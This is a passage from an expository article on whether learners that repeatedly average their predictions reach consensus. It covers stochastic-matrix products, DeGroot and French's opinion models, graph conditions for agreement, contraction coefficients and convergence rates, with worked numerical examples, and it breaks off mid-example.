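# When learners with different data average repeatedly, do they come to agree? Products of stochastic matrices and consensus on shared predictions

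## Repeated averaging among learners: the setting and the terms

In repeated averaging, each member of a group holds a number or a list of numbers, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of those held by the group. Social psychologists used the procedure in the 1950s to model how opinions spread. Statisticians later used it to pool the judgements of experts, and engineers used it to let separate machines agree on a common value without a central computer. In machine learning, the members are models that have trained on different data and so make different predictions for the same input.

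Whether such a group comes to agree depends on the weights used in the averaging. Each round of averaging can be represented by a stochastic matrix, a square table of nonnegative numbers in which every row sums to one, and many rounds by a product of these matrices. The group comes to agree from every starting point exactly when the rows of that product become identical.

### One round, and then many

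A learner is a model together with the data it has trained on. Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, study N learners who prefer not to send each other their labelled examples, for reasons of privacy, ownership or storage. One of the paper's test cases uses skin-lesion images from the imaging systems of six hospitals. The learners all hold the same set of unlabelled inputs, written X\*. Each learner runs its model on X\* and sends the predictions to the others. Nobody has the correct labels for X\*, so each learner decides how much weight to give every prediction, including its own.

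Write w_ij for the weight that learner i gives to learner j, and x_i(t) for the value that learner i holds after round t. Then

x_i(t) = w_i1 x_1(t−1) + w_i2 x_2(t−1) + … + w_iN x_N(t−1).

The mixing matrix W contains all the weights for one round. Row i holds the weights that learner i uses to compute its next value. The matrix is row-stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row sums to 1, so each new value is a weighted average. For example, a learner that mixes 0.3 and 0.9 in any proportions gets a value from 0.3 to 0.9. Fan and colleagues call W a trust matrix, and Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, call it an interaction matrix.

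With all the values stacked in a column x(t), the N equations become one:

x(t) = W(t) x(t−1), and therefore x(t) = W(t) W(t−1) … W(1) x(0).

W carries a round number because the weights can change between rounds. In the method of Fan and colleagues, each learner recomputes its weights in every round from the predictions it has just received. The product formula still holds, so the outcome is the product of whatever matrices this rule produces, applied to the starting values.

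Each new matrix goes on the left of the product, and the order matters. Suppose two learners have values 0.9 and 0.3. If learner 1 first copies learner 2, and in the next round learner 2 copies learner 1, both end at 0.3. If the two rounds are swapped, both end at 0.9. Probability theorists usually add each new matrix on the right instead. *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* (2025) covers both orders, with forward products for random processes and backward products for averaging. If every round uses the same matrix W, both orders give the same power of W.

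### Three learners and one question

Suppose three learners each estimate the probability that a shared input belongs to some class, for example that a lesion is malignant. Learner 1 gives 0.9, learner 2 gives 0.3 and learner 3 gives 0.6. They then average their predictions repeatedly, using the same weights in every round.

| | Weight on learner 1 | Weight on learner 2 | Weight on learner 3 | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
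|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.612 |
| Learner 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.534 |
| Learner 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.537 |

After the first step, learner 1's value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69, and the other entries follow the same way. The spread (the largest value minus the smallest) falls from 0.6 to 0.21 and then to 0.078.

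We can also compute the round 2 predictions directly from the starting values by multiplying W by itself first. The rows of the product are (0.43, 0.39, 0.18), (0.26, 0.48, 0.26) and (0.18, 0.39, 0.43), and applying the first row to the starting values gives 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.612, as before. Each row gives the weights of the original predictions in one learner's current prediction. Learner 1 gives learner 3 a weight of only 0.1 in each round, but after two rounds learner 3's original prediction has a weight of 0.18 in learner 1's. Of that, 0.12 comes directly from learner 3, in one round or the other, and 0.06 comes through learner 2.

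After eight rounds the rows are (0.288, 0.429, 0.284), (0.286, 0.429, 0.286) and (0.284, 0.429, 0.288). They have become nearly the same row. Each learner is then computing nearly the same mixture of the three original predictions, so it hardly matters which learner one asks: the answer is about 0.557. (The plain mean of the starting values is 0.6, so the learners have agreed on something else.)

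### Agreement as a property of the matrices

In the literature, *consensus* means that all the values tend to a common number, whatever the starting values were. The definition includes every starting point because learners that all begin at 0.5 agree forever under any weights, so their agreement is not due to the weights.

Learners reach consensus from every starting point exactly when the rows of the product of their mixing matrices approach one common row as more matrices are multiplied in. Suppose the rows approach a common row with entries π_1, …, π_N. Then every learner's value approaches π_1 x_1(0) + … + π_N x_N(0). Conversely, suppose the learners reach consensus from every starting point. If learner 1 starts at 1 and everyone else starts at 0, the learners' values are the first column of the product, so all the entries in that column must approach one value. The same argument applies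 to each of the other columns, so the rows approach one common row.

A row-stochastic matrix with identical rows has rank one, so the limit the argument aims to establish is called the "rank-one limit". The common row contains the influence weights, where π_j is learner j's share in the agreed value. In the example, the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, note that averaging never raises the largest value in the group or lowers the smallest, so the spread never grows. The spread can stop shrinking before it reaches zero, however. Suppose learners 1 and 3 always keep their own values, while learner 2 gives weight one third to each of the three values. The tutorial works through exactly these weights. From the starting values above, the group converges to 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, so the learners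 do not reach consensus.

### The vocabulary of weights and graphs

The communication graph shows what went wrong in that last case. It has a dot for each learner and an arrow from i to j whenever w_ij is greater than zero, so an arrow means "i listens to j". The graph shows which weights are zero but not the sizes of the others. Much of the literature, including the tutorial by Proskurnikov and Tempo, draws the arrows the other way, from the one who influences to the one who listens, so a reader who moves between papers has to check the direction.

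A positive matrix has no zero entries, so everybody listens to everybody in a single round, as in the running example. A weaker condition is that the matrix be irreducible, which means you can get from every learner to every other by following arrows, perhaps in several steps. For example, if learners form a ring and each listens only to its left-hand neighbour, every view eventually reaches every learner. The group with two unmovable members is not irreducible, because the only arrow out of learner 1 leads back to itself. Consensus does not require irreducibility, since if everybody listens to learner 1 and learner 1 listens only to itself, they all end up holding learner 1's value.

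The ring fails to reach agreement for a different reason. In the smallest ring, two learners each adopt the other's value outright, so if they start at 0.9 and 0.3, they swap these values every round forever. A graph is aperiodic when its loop lengths have no common divisor above 1, and this graph is periodic because every closed loop has even length. An irreducible graph is aperiodic if any learner gives its own value some weight, since that adds a loop of length 1. If each of the two learners gives its own value a weight of 0.1 and the other's 0.9, one round takes them from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.36 and 0.84. The order of their values still reverses each round, but the spread falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and keeps shrinking by a fifth per round.

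A doubly stochastic matrix is a row-stochastic matrix whose columns also sum to 1, so the total weight each learner receives equals the total weight it gives out. An SIA (stochastic, indecomposable, aperiodic) matrix is a stochastic matrix whose powers converge to a matrix with identical rows. This definition does not guarantee that a product of several different SIA matrices converges in the same way.

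### Where the model came from

The social psychologist John R. P. French proposed the first version of this model in 1956, as a theory of power. He treated an opinion as a point on a scale and influence as a force along it that grows with the distance between two people's opinions. A person under influence moves to the point where the pull of the others balances his own resistance. If all the forces are equally strong, that point is the mean of his own opinion and those of the people who influence him, and the weights in these averages form a row-stochastic matrix. French wanted to find each person's share in the group's final opinion, and he stated several of his conditions for agreement without proof.

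The mathematician Frank Harary supplied the missing criterion in a chapter of *Studies in Social Power* (1959), edited by Dorwin Cartwright. He saw that raising French's matrix W to higher powers is what probability theorists do with a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If w_ij is the probability of a jump from i to j, the powers of W give the probabilities after two jumps, three jumps and so on. Theorems about chains whose long-run probabilities don't depend on the starting state therefore become theorems about groups that reach unanimity. In one of Harary's examples, three people can all influence one another directly or indirectly, and the rows of the powers approach (0.42, 0.29, 0.29), which he called the members' relative influence. He also found that his criterion still held when people differed in how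 strongly they resisted influence.

DeGroot (1974) came to the same equation from statistics. He studied a team or committee whose members each have a probability distribution for some unknown quantity, and described both the process that leads to a consensus and the distribution they agree on. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, an earlier proposal had defined a panel's consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game, which has to be found by convex optimisation. A later heuristic replaced this with a simple weighted average, and DeGroot repeated the average. His experts can give one another any weights they like, and none needs to know the opinions of the whole panel.

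DeGroot's model has a mixed record as a description of how people reach consensus. Abramson's *Some Selected Consensus Approaches* reports a 1978 test by Moskowitz and Bajgier, in which groups estimated quantities such as the percentage of Purdue students on academic probation. Some groups discussed the question as a panel, and others used the Delphi procedure of separate answers and feedback. The model with constant weights did not appear to predict how either kind of group reached consensus. The weights shifted, at least over the first few rounds, and members with more concentrated distributions seemed to get more weight. Models that tied the weights to that concentration did considerably better, which is evidence against fixed weights more than against averaging itself.

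Computer scientists and control engineers have less reason to worry about this, because they can program processors, sensors and vehicles to reach a common value by averaging. Through this work, control theorists rediscovered several of the social models and added the case where links between machines appear and disappear.

### Opinions, predictions and parameters

The same equation can describe averaging of opinions or of model parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For opinions, it is a hypothesis about behaviour, and a researcher has to estimate or guess W. For parameters, it is an update rule that replaces each learner's parameters with a weighted average. In federated learning, a central server collects the parameters and returns one average to every learner. The mixing matrix for this step already has identical rows, so the learners agree after one round, until they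 train again. Gossip methods have no server, and each learner averages with a few neighbours. Both approaches require models of the same shape so that their parameters correspond.

Predictions on shared inputs avoid that restriction, but a learner cannot simply overwrite its predictions with an average. In the method of Fan and colleagues, the weighted average of the predictions becomes a pseudo-label, a target on which the learner then trains. The equation x(t) = W(t) x(t−1) therefore holds only to the extent that the learner's predictions match the target after training.

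Learners can make identical predictions with different parameters. For example, a toy model multiplies its input by u and then by v. A learner with u = v = 1 and another with u = v = −1 both return the input unchanged, but averaging their parameters gives u = v = 0, and the resulting model outputs zero for every input. In a milder case from Fan and colleagues, three learners fit curves to different data and, after twenty rounds of exchange, agree on X\* while their parameters still differ. Agreement on X\* also doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs.

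If each learner holds a thousand predictions or a million parameters, each prediction or parameter evolves as a separate column of numbers under the same W(t). A proof of consensus for one therefore applies to all of them.

The same questions apply to a panel of experts, a network of sensors or a set of neural networks. Is each update really an average of what the others hold? Do the weights let a view spread through the whole group, even if some learners never communicate directly? If the weights change, do they stay large enough? Learners that put more and more weight on themselves may stop moving before they agree. The data also matter. In French's model, people change their opinions only under one another's influence, but a learner that retrains on its own examples between rounds can be pulled away from the average, however well the weights are chosen.

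## Fixed weights: checking the graph and counting the rounds

Agreement is easiest to check when each learner uses the same weights in every round. After t rounds, x(t) = W^t x(0). Whether the learners agree depends only on the communication graph, while the sizes of the weights affect how fast they agree and on what value.

### The theorem for one matrix

Oskar Perron proved the basic result in 1907 for positive matrices, and Georg Frobenius extended it in 1912 to matrices with some zeros. Applied to a mixing matrix, it says that if W is irreducible and aperiodic, then W^t approaches a matrix whose rows all equal one row π as t grows. The entries of π are all positive, and π is the only row of weights summing to 1 that satisfies πW = π. (A later section covers how to read π and how to choose it.)

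The reason lies in the eigenvectors of W. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per learner, that a round of averaging multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. If all learners hold the same value, averaging changes nothing, so that pattern has eigenvalue 1. No eigenvalue has a modulus (distance from zero) above 1, because an average is never further from zero than the furthest of the numbers that go into it. If no pattern of disagreement has an eigenvalue of modulus 1, every disagreement shrinks to zero and the learners converge to a common value. Otherwise, some disagreement can persist.

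If the graph is irreducible, the only patterns with eigenvalue 1, meaning those that averaging leaves unchanged, are the ones in which every learner holds the same value. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) proves this by looking at a learner with the highest value in such a pattern. Its new value is an average of values no higher than its own and still equals the highest value, so every learner it gives weight to must also hold the highest value. The same applies to the learners they give weight to, and so on along the arrows. In an irreducible graph the arrows lead to every learner, so all the values are equal.

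Aperiodicity excludes the remaining eigenvalues of modulus 1, such as −1, whose patterns flip or rotate for ever without shrinking. Self-weight usually provides it, but Golub and Jackson give an example without any. Learner 1 splits its weight equally between learners 2 and 3, learner 2 copies learner 1, and learner 3 copies learner 2. The graph has loops of lengths 2 and 3, so it is aperiodic, and the rows of W^t approach (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). After four rounds, learner 3's value still contains nothing of its own starting value. After the fifth, every learner's value contains a share of every starting value. When both conditions hold, N learners need at most N² − 2N + 2 rounds to reach this point, which is five for three learners, so one can test both conditions at once by raising W to that power and looking for zeros.

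### Two ways to fail

Agreement fails most simply when the group splits into two halves that never average with each other. Suppose learners 1 and 2 average their values equally, and learners 3 and 4 do the same. If the four start at 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the first pair reaches 0.6 and the second 0.4 after one round, and they stay there. The disagreement between the pairs persists because it is an eigenvector of the weight matrix with eigenvalue 1.

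Even a small weight between the pairs is enough for the learners to agree eventually. Suppose each learner gives the other pair a total weight of 0.01, split equally, and divides the rest equally within its own pair. The gap between the pairs then shrinks by 2% per round, but after 100 rounds it has only fallen from 0.2 to about 0.027.

The other failure is the swap from the previous section, where two learners copy each other outright:

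W = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The powers of this matrix alternate between W and the identity matrix, which leaves every value unchanged. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Blondel and Olshevsky (2012), in *How to Decide Consensus?*, describe the general form, in which two separate sets of learners each listen only to the other. Golub and Jackson's aperiodic trio takes this form if learner 3 copies learner 1 instead of learner 2. If the learners start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, learner 1 moves to 0.45 and the other two move to 0.9. The two sets then swap values every round, forever.

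The two learners in the swap come to agree if each keeps a weight s on its own value, for any s strictly between 0 and 1. Each round then multiplies the gap between them by 2s − 1, which is smaller than 1 in size. With s = 0.5 they agree in one round. With s = 0.9 the gap shrinks as fast as in the earlier example with s = 0.1, but without changing sign. They also come to agree if only one learner gives itself weight s and the other goes on copying, since each round then multiplies the gap by −(1 − s).

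*Economic Networks* describes a blunter remedy from PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank replaces W with δW plus (1 − δ) times the matrix of uniform weights, for some δ between 0 and 1. Each learner then gives a share 1 − δ of its weight to the plain mean of the group. That share is the same for everyone, so each round multiplies the spread by at most δ, whatever W was. With δ = 0.85, a thousandfold reduction takes at most 43 rounds. This removes both failures, but only because every learner now hears from all the others.

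### What agreement needs

Irreducibility is sufficient for agreement but, as the previous section noted, not necessary. The smallest example is

W = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]].

Learner 1 never moves, and learner 2 moves half the remaining distance towards it in each round. If they start at 0.9 and 0.3, learner 2 passes through 0.6, 0.75 and 0.825 and converges to 0.9.

Such a matrix is easy to mistake for an irreducible one. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) correctly states the theorem for graphs that are strongly connected (irreducible) and aperiodic, but illustrates it with [[1, 0], [0.8, 0.2]]. It describes this matrix as strongly connected, although agent 1 gives no weight to agent 2. The agents start at 0.3 and 0.6 and do come to agree on 0.3, but the stated theorem doesn't cover this case.

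A weaker condition of DeGroot's, restated in *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit* (Agaev and Chebotarev, 2011), covers these cases. The learners reach consensus if some power of W has a column without zeros. Suppose column j of W^k has no zeros. Then after k rounds every learner's value includes a positive share of learner j's starting value. Let r be the smallest of these shares. Each value is now r times learner j's starting value plus (1 − r) times some weighted average of all the starting values. The first part is the same for everyone, so the spread is at most (1 − r) times what it was. Because the weights are fixed, every further k rounds shrink the spread by at least the same factor, so it goes to zero.

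Roger Berger proved in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reaching a Consensus Using DeGroot's Method* (1981) that the condition is also necessary. If the rows of W^t approach a common row π, at least one entry π_j is positive, because the entries of π sum to 1. Every entry in column j of W^t approaches π_j, so the whole column is positive from some power onwards.

One can check the same condition on the graph without computing matrix powers. Call a group of learners closed if its members give no weight to anyone outside it, and minimal if it contains no smaller closed group. The learners reach consensus from every starting point exactly when there is a single minimal closed group and that group is aperiodic. Everyone outside can then reach it, because the learners that an outsider can reach form a closed group, which must contain the minimal one. To check a real system, Blondel and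 Olshevsky suggest collapsing every set of learners who can all reach one another into a single dot and counting the dots that no arrow leaves. If there is exactly one, the group it represents must also be aperiodic, which depends on the lengths of its loops and is guaranteed if any learner in it gives weight to itself.

Without irreducibility, some learners can be outside the closed group. Agaev and Chebotarev point out that these learners have no influence on the final value, however many there are. In the two-learner example, the final value reflects nothing that learner 2 learned from its data.

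Learners can also combine probabilities with a logarithmic pool, which multiplies them together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. Gilardoni and Clayton, in *On Reaching a Consensus*, put such pools into DeGroot's model and found essentially the same consensus properties as with the arithmetic mean. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the weights in W, so the theorem applies to the log-odds as long as nobody starts at exactly 0 or 1. The agreed value differs, and the three learners of the running example would settle at 0.594 rather than 0.557.

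### Stubborn learners

A stubborn learner gives all its weight to itself, so it is a closed group of one. The condition on closed groups therefore determines how it affects the others.

If there is one stubborn learner and everyone else can reach it, everyone ends at its value, whatever the size of the weights. Suppose 99 learners each give a weight of 0.001 to a stubborn hundredth and spread the rest evenly among themselves. They will abandon their own view completely, but slowly, covering half the remaining distance about every 700 rounds. An observer who stopped after 50 rounds would see 99 learners in close agreement and one outlier, and might well conclude that the outlier had failed to influence the others.

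*Economic Networks* has an example with four agents in which agent 1 listens to nobody else, and all four end with agent 1's belief. If agent 1 instead gives a weight of 0.2 to agent 4, the graph becomes irreducible and agent 1's influence weight falls from 1 to 0.56. Agents 2, 3 and 4 then have influence weights of 0.15, 0.07 and 0.22.

Two stubborn learners with different values make agreement impossible, because each is a closed group. Take the previous section's case, with learners 1 and 3 fixed at 0.9 and 0.6. If learner 2 gives weight a to learner 1 and weight b to learner 3, it settles at (0.9a + 0.6b)/(a + b). Its self-weight affects only how long it takes to get there, and its starting value drops out. (Whether language-model agents are stubborn in this sense is an empirical matter, for a later section.)

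Once the members of a closed group have agreed, the group behaves like a single stubborn learner. Agaev and Chebotarev work through a system of seven agents in which agents 1 to 3 form one closed group and agents 4 and 5 another. Agent 6 gives a weight of 0.4 to the first group, 0.3 to itself and 0.3 to agent 7. Agent 7 gives 0.2 to the second group, 0.2 to agent 6 and 0.6 to itself. In the limit, agent 6's value is a weighted average of the two groups' values, with 73% of the weight on the first group and 27% on the second. For agent 7, the weights are 36% and 64%. If the two groups settle at 0.9 and 0.3, agents 6 and 7 end at about 0.74 and 0.52, so the system settles permanently at four different values.

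Such a system can still reach agreement if its closed groups happen to settle on the same value. To bring this about, Agaev and Chebotarev replace the starting values, before any averaging, with the nearest set from which the system does agree. If the stubborn learners start at 0.9 and 0.6, this moves both to 0.75, and learner 2 then converges to the same value. The method requires the stubborn learners to accept new values, which they are unlikely to do.

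### How many rounds

The eigenvalues that decide whether the learners agree also give the speed. In the running example they are 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The pattern for 0.5 is (1, 0, −1), a disagreement between learners 1 and 3, and the pattern for 0.3 is (3, −4, 3), in which learner 2 differs from the other two. The starting values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 are a sum of these patterns and a common value, so after t rounds

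x(t) = 0.557 (1, 1, 1) + 0.15 × 0.5^t (1, 0, −1) + 0.064 × 0.3^t (3, −4, 3).

The last term vanishes first. From round 3 onwards, learner 1 has the highest value and learner 3 the lowest, and the spread is 0.3 × 0.5^t, which halves every round. In the long run, the eigenvalue with the second-largest modulus determines how fast the learners converge, because its pattern is the last to vanish. The difference between 1 and that modulus is the *spectral gap*.

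Gorbunov, Rogozin and colleagues (2020), in *Recent theoretical advances in decentralized distributed convex optimization*, give a bound that holds from the first round when W is symmetric, so that any two learners give each other equal weight. Measure disagreement by the square root of the sum of the squared distances from the mean, and write λ for the second-largest modulus. Each round then multiplies the disagreement by λ at most. To cut it a thousandfold, it is enough that λ^t ≤ 0.001, that is

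t ≥ ln 1000 / (−ln λ), where ln 1000 ≈ 6.908.

When λ is close to 1, this is roughly 6.908 divided by the spectral gap.

Now put N learners on a ring and let each give one third to itself and one third to each of its two neighbours. These are the Metropolis weights, a standard choice that Gorbunov and colleagues describe, in which two neighbours give each other 1/(1 + d) and d is the larger of their numbers of neighbours. The patterns are waves around the ring. If learner j holds cos(2πkj/N) for some whole number k, its two neighbours' values add up to 2 cos(2πk/N) times its own, and so a round multiplies the whole pattern by

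1/3 + (2/3) cos(2πk/N).

With k = 0, every learner holds the same value and the eigenvalue is 1. The disagreement that decays most slowly is k = 1, a single wave with half of the ring above the mean and half below.

For N = 10, cos 36° is 0.8090, so λ = 0.8727 and −ln λ = 0.1362. Dividing 6.908 by 0.1362 gives 50.7, or 51 rounds. For N = 100, cos 3.6° is 0.998027, so λ = 0.998684 and −ln λ = 0.0013164, which gives about 5,250 rounds. Ten times as many learners need about a hundred times as many rounds, because the spectral gap shrinks roughly as 13.2/N².

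| Fixed weights | Second-largest modulus | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging, everyone with everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Running example, 3 learners | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ring of 10 | 0.8727 | 51 |
| Two pairs, weight 0.01 across | 0.98 | 342 |
| Ring of 100 | 0.99868 | 5,248 |

The formula slightly overestimates the rounds needed in the running example, where nine are enough, because only half of the initial spread belonged to the slow pattern.

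The ring converges slowly, even though every learner on a ring of 100 is influenced by everyone's starting value after 50 rounds. By then, the weight on the learner directly opposite is only 2/3^50, or about 3 × 10^−24. Golub and Jackson relate slow convergence to groups that place most of their weight on their own members. Any contiguous half of the ring is such a group, since it connects to the other half at only two places. The ring also takes more messages than uniform averaging. With 100 learners, it takes 200 messages per round, or more than a million over the 5,248 rounds, while uniform averaging takes 9,900 in one round.

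For matrices that are not symmetric, λ describes only the long run and can be badly misleading before then. Suppose 100 learners are in a line, the first never changes its prediction, and each of the others copies the one in front. All the eigenvalues except the 1 are 0, as they are for uniform averaging, which reaches agreement in one round. But if the first learner starts at 0.9 and the others at 0.3, the spread stays at 0.6 for 98 rounds and drops to zero in the 99th. For such a system it is safer to check how many rounds pass before W^t has a column with only positive entries, and how small those entries are.

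A designer who can choose the graph can do much better than a ring. Suppose 128 learners are numbered from 0 to 127 in seven binary digits, and two learners are linked when their numbers differ in exactly one digit. This graph is a seven-dimensional cube, in which each learner has seven neighbours. With fixed Metropolis weights of one eighth, λ is 0.75 and reducing disagreement a thousandfold takes 25 rounds, against about 8,600 on a ring of the same size. Weights that change between rounds are faster still. *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* proves that any network of 2^m learners whose links include an m-dimensional cube can average exactly in m rounds. In the first round, each learner averages its value with that of the neighbour whose number differs in the first digit. The second round does the same for the second digit, and so on. After seven rounds and 896 messages, all 128 learners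 hold the exact mean of the starting values. The rounds have to differ, because repeating any one of them would only average values within 64 separate pairs.

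## Changing weights: why a long product of positive matrices gets identical rows

On the cube, changing the weights between rounds made agreement faster. It can also make agreement much slower, and the eigenvalues of the separate matrices give no warning of this. Suppose three learners alternate between two sets of weights:

W_odd = [[0.01, 0.01, 0.98], [0.98, 0.01, 0.01], [0.01, 0.01, 0.98]],

W_even = [[0.01, 0.98, 0.01], [0.01, 0.01, 0.98], [0.01, 0.01, 0.98]].

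Both matrices are positive, and each has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A group that used the same one in every round would agree exactly after two rounds. But if the group alternates between them, with learner 1 starting at 1 and the others at 0, the spread shrinks by only 3% per round, and a thousandfold reduction takes 227 rounds. In odd rounds learner 2's new value comes mostly from learner 1, and in even rounds learner 1's comes mostly from learner 2, so learner 1's starting value mixes only slowly with learner 3's.

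Seneta points out in *Non-negative matrices and Markov chains* that fixed weights involve only powers of a single matrix, so it doesn't matter which round one starts counting from. When the weights change, the eigenvectors change too, and one matrix can turn a disagreement that the previous matrix would soon have removed into one that survives. The proof of agreement therefore needs a measure that covers every possible disagreement and applies to one round at a time.

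### The overlap between two rows

Take the rows of two learners, compare them entry by entry, and add up the smaller weight from each comparison. This sum is the overlap of the two rows, the weight that both learners give to the same sources. In the running example, learners 1 and 3 have the rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The other two pairs each have an overlap of 0.6. The contraction coefficient of W is 1 minus the smallest overlap:

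τ(W) = 1 − min over pairs i, j of [min(w_i1, w_j1) + … + min(w_iN, w_jN)].

For the running example, τ(W) = 0.5. The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical, and 1 if some pair of learners has no source in common. Many papers write it as half the largest sum of absolute differences between two rows. The two forms are equal because |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b) and every row sums to 1. *Perfect Sampling from the Limit of Deterministic Products of Stochastic Matrices* (Stenflo, 2008) gives both forms and uses the name Dobrushin ergodic coefficient, while other authors call it the coefficient of ergodicity.

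One round of averaging multiplies the spread by at most τ(W). To prove this, take two learners i and j whose rows have overlap s. Each new value has two parts. The weights that i and j share contribute the same amount to both values, so this part cancels when we subtract one value from the other. The leftover weights of each learner sum to 1 − s. Learner i's leftover part is at most (1 − s) times the largest value in the group, and learner j's is at least (1 − s) times the smallest. The new values of i and j therefore differ by at most (1 − s) times the old spread. Since no pair has an overlap below 1 − τ(W),

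new spread ≤ τ(W) × old spread.

Ofir, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Seminorms and their Applications*, trace this inequality to Seneta.

In round 1 of the running example, the largest difference between new values is between learners 1 and 2. Both put at least 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on learners 1, 2 and 3. Learner 1 puts another 0.4 on itself, and learner 2 puts another 0.3 on itself and 0.1 on learner 3. Their new values therefore differ by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.21. The bound is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is loose because learners 1 and 3 have the least overlap but learner 3 starts in the middle of the group. If learner 3 started at 0.3 instead, the spread would fall to exactly half.

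No smaller factor works for all starting values. Popescu and Vaidya (2026), in *Rank-One Fluctuations in Averaging-Learning Dynamics*, show that every matrix W has starting values whose spread is multiplied by exactly τ(W). If i and j are the two learners with the least overlap, one such choice assigns 1 to every source that i weights more than j does and 0 to every other source.

The coefficient is below 1 exactly when every two learners give weight to at least one common source. Such a matrix is called *scrambling*. Positive matrices are always scrambling, because every learner is a common source. On the ring of ten learners, two learners on opposite sides have no common neighbour, so τ = 1 and the inequality gives no information, even though the learners do come to agree. For such sparse matrices, one has to apply the coefficient to the product of several rounds.

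### Many rounds

The inequality holds in each round for that round's matrix, so the factors multiply:

spread after t rounds ≤ τ(W(t)) × … × τ(W(1)) × starting spread.

For the running example, the bound is 0.30 after one round and 0.15 after two, while the actual spreads are 0.21 and 0.078. From round 3 onwards, the actual spread is 0.3 × 0.5^t, which is half the bound of 0.6 × 0.5^t, and both halve each round. For the alternating pair at the start of this section, both coefficients are 0.97 and the bound equals the actual spread in every round.

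The coefficient of a product is also at most the product of the coefficients, so τ(W(2)W(1)) ≤ τ(W(2)) τ(W(1)). This holds because τ(M) is the largest spread that M can leave when the starting spread is 1. From that start, W(1) leaves a spread of at most τ(W(1)), and W(2) then leaves at most τ(W(2)) times that. In the running example, the rows of W² for learners 1 and 3 have an overlap of 0.75, so τ(W²) = 0.25, which equals τ(W)² = 0.5².

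Column j of W(t)…W(1) holds the learners' values after t rounds if learner j starts at 1 and everyone else at 0. The starting spread is 1, so the entries in any column differ by at most the product of the coefficients. If that product goes to zero, the rows become identical in the limit.

Stenflo gives another proof, which shows why a common source matters. It treats the weights as probabilities and traces each learner's value back to round 1. It picks a source at random using the weights in the learner's row of the latest matrix, then picks from that source's row in the matrix before, and so on. The learner's value is the average, over these random histories, of the starting value each one reaches. In the running example, the smallest entries of the three columns are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5. Every row has at least these weights, so at each step back, with probability 0.5, all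 learners pick from the same proportions, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. One pick can then serve for all of them, and their histories coincide from that point back. The chance of no common pick in t rounds is 0.5^t, which limits how far apart the rows of the product can be.

The same construction shows that the outcome depends mostly on the early rounds. Every history passes through the earliest common pick, wherever it has been in later rounds, so only the picks from there back to round 1 affect where it ends. In the running example, the earliest common pick comes in round 2 on average. Stenflo uses this to draw a learner at random with probabilities exactly equal to the influence weights, without computing the limit of the product.

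### Why the learners settle on a value

If the spread between the learners goes to zero, they approach a single fixed value as well as one another. Averaging never raises the maximum or lowers the minimum, so each has a limit, and the two limits are equal when the spread goes to zero. Without this property, the learners could draw closer together while their shared value kept changing.

After round 2 of the running example, the agreed value must lie between 0.534 and 0.612, even if the learners choose completely different weights from round 3 onwards. *On the Stability of Products of Stochastic Matrices* (Anthonisse and Tijms, 1975) applies the same argument to the columns of the product. In each column the largest entry never rises and the smallest never falls, so the product converges to a matrix with identical rows.

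The common row depends on the starting round. Popescu and Vaidya show that the influence weights π(s) of a group that starts with round s satisfy π(s) = π(s+1) W(s), which replaces the equation π = πW for fixed weights.

This argument fails if learners can extrapolate. Suppose learner 1 starts at 0 and learner 2 at 1. In round t, learner 1 adopts learner 2's value, while learner 2 moves away from learner 1's old value by t/(t+1) times the gap between them. Learner 2 then puts weight −t/(t+1) on learner 1's value and 1 + t/(t+1) on its own, and these weights still sum to 1. The gap after t rounds is 1/(t+1), which goes to zero, but learner 1's value is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which grows without bound. Popescu and Vaidya allow negative weights, so they distinguish *agreement*, in which the differences vanish, from *consensus*, in which the values also converge. When some weights are negative, they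 prove consensus under the stronger condition that the products of the coefficients have a finite sum over all rounds. In this example the products are 1/(t+1), and their sum is infinite.

The contraction argument still works when learners reach the average only approximately, provided their errors are small. If every learner misses its target by at most e, the new spread is at most τ(W) times the old one plus 2e. If also τ(W(t)) ≤ ρ < 1 in every round, the spread is at most 2e/(1 − ρ) plus a term that shrinks to zero. In the running example, errors of up to 0.01 would eventually leave a spread of at most 0.04. Popescu and Vaidya prove that the learners still converge to one common value if the errors over all rounds have a finite sum. If the errors are random, independent and equally large in every round, the learners stay close together, but their common value wanders like a random walk,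 with deviations that grow in proportion to √t.

### Products in the other order

For a Markov chain whose jump probabilities change from step to step, the product runs in the opposite order, W(1)W(2)…W(t). Row i then gives the probabilities of being in each state after t jumps from state i. The coefficients multiply in either order, so the rows approach one another under the same condition as before, but they may all keep changing as t grows.

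The simplest example uses two matrices that each have identical rows already:

A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.8, 0.2]] and B = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.2, 0.8]].

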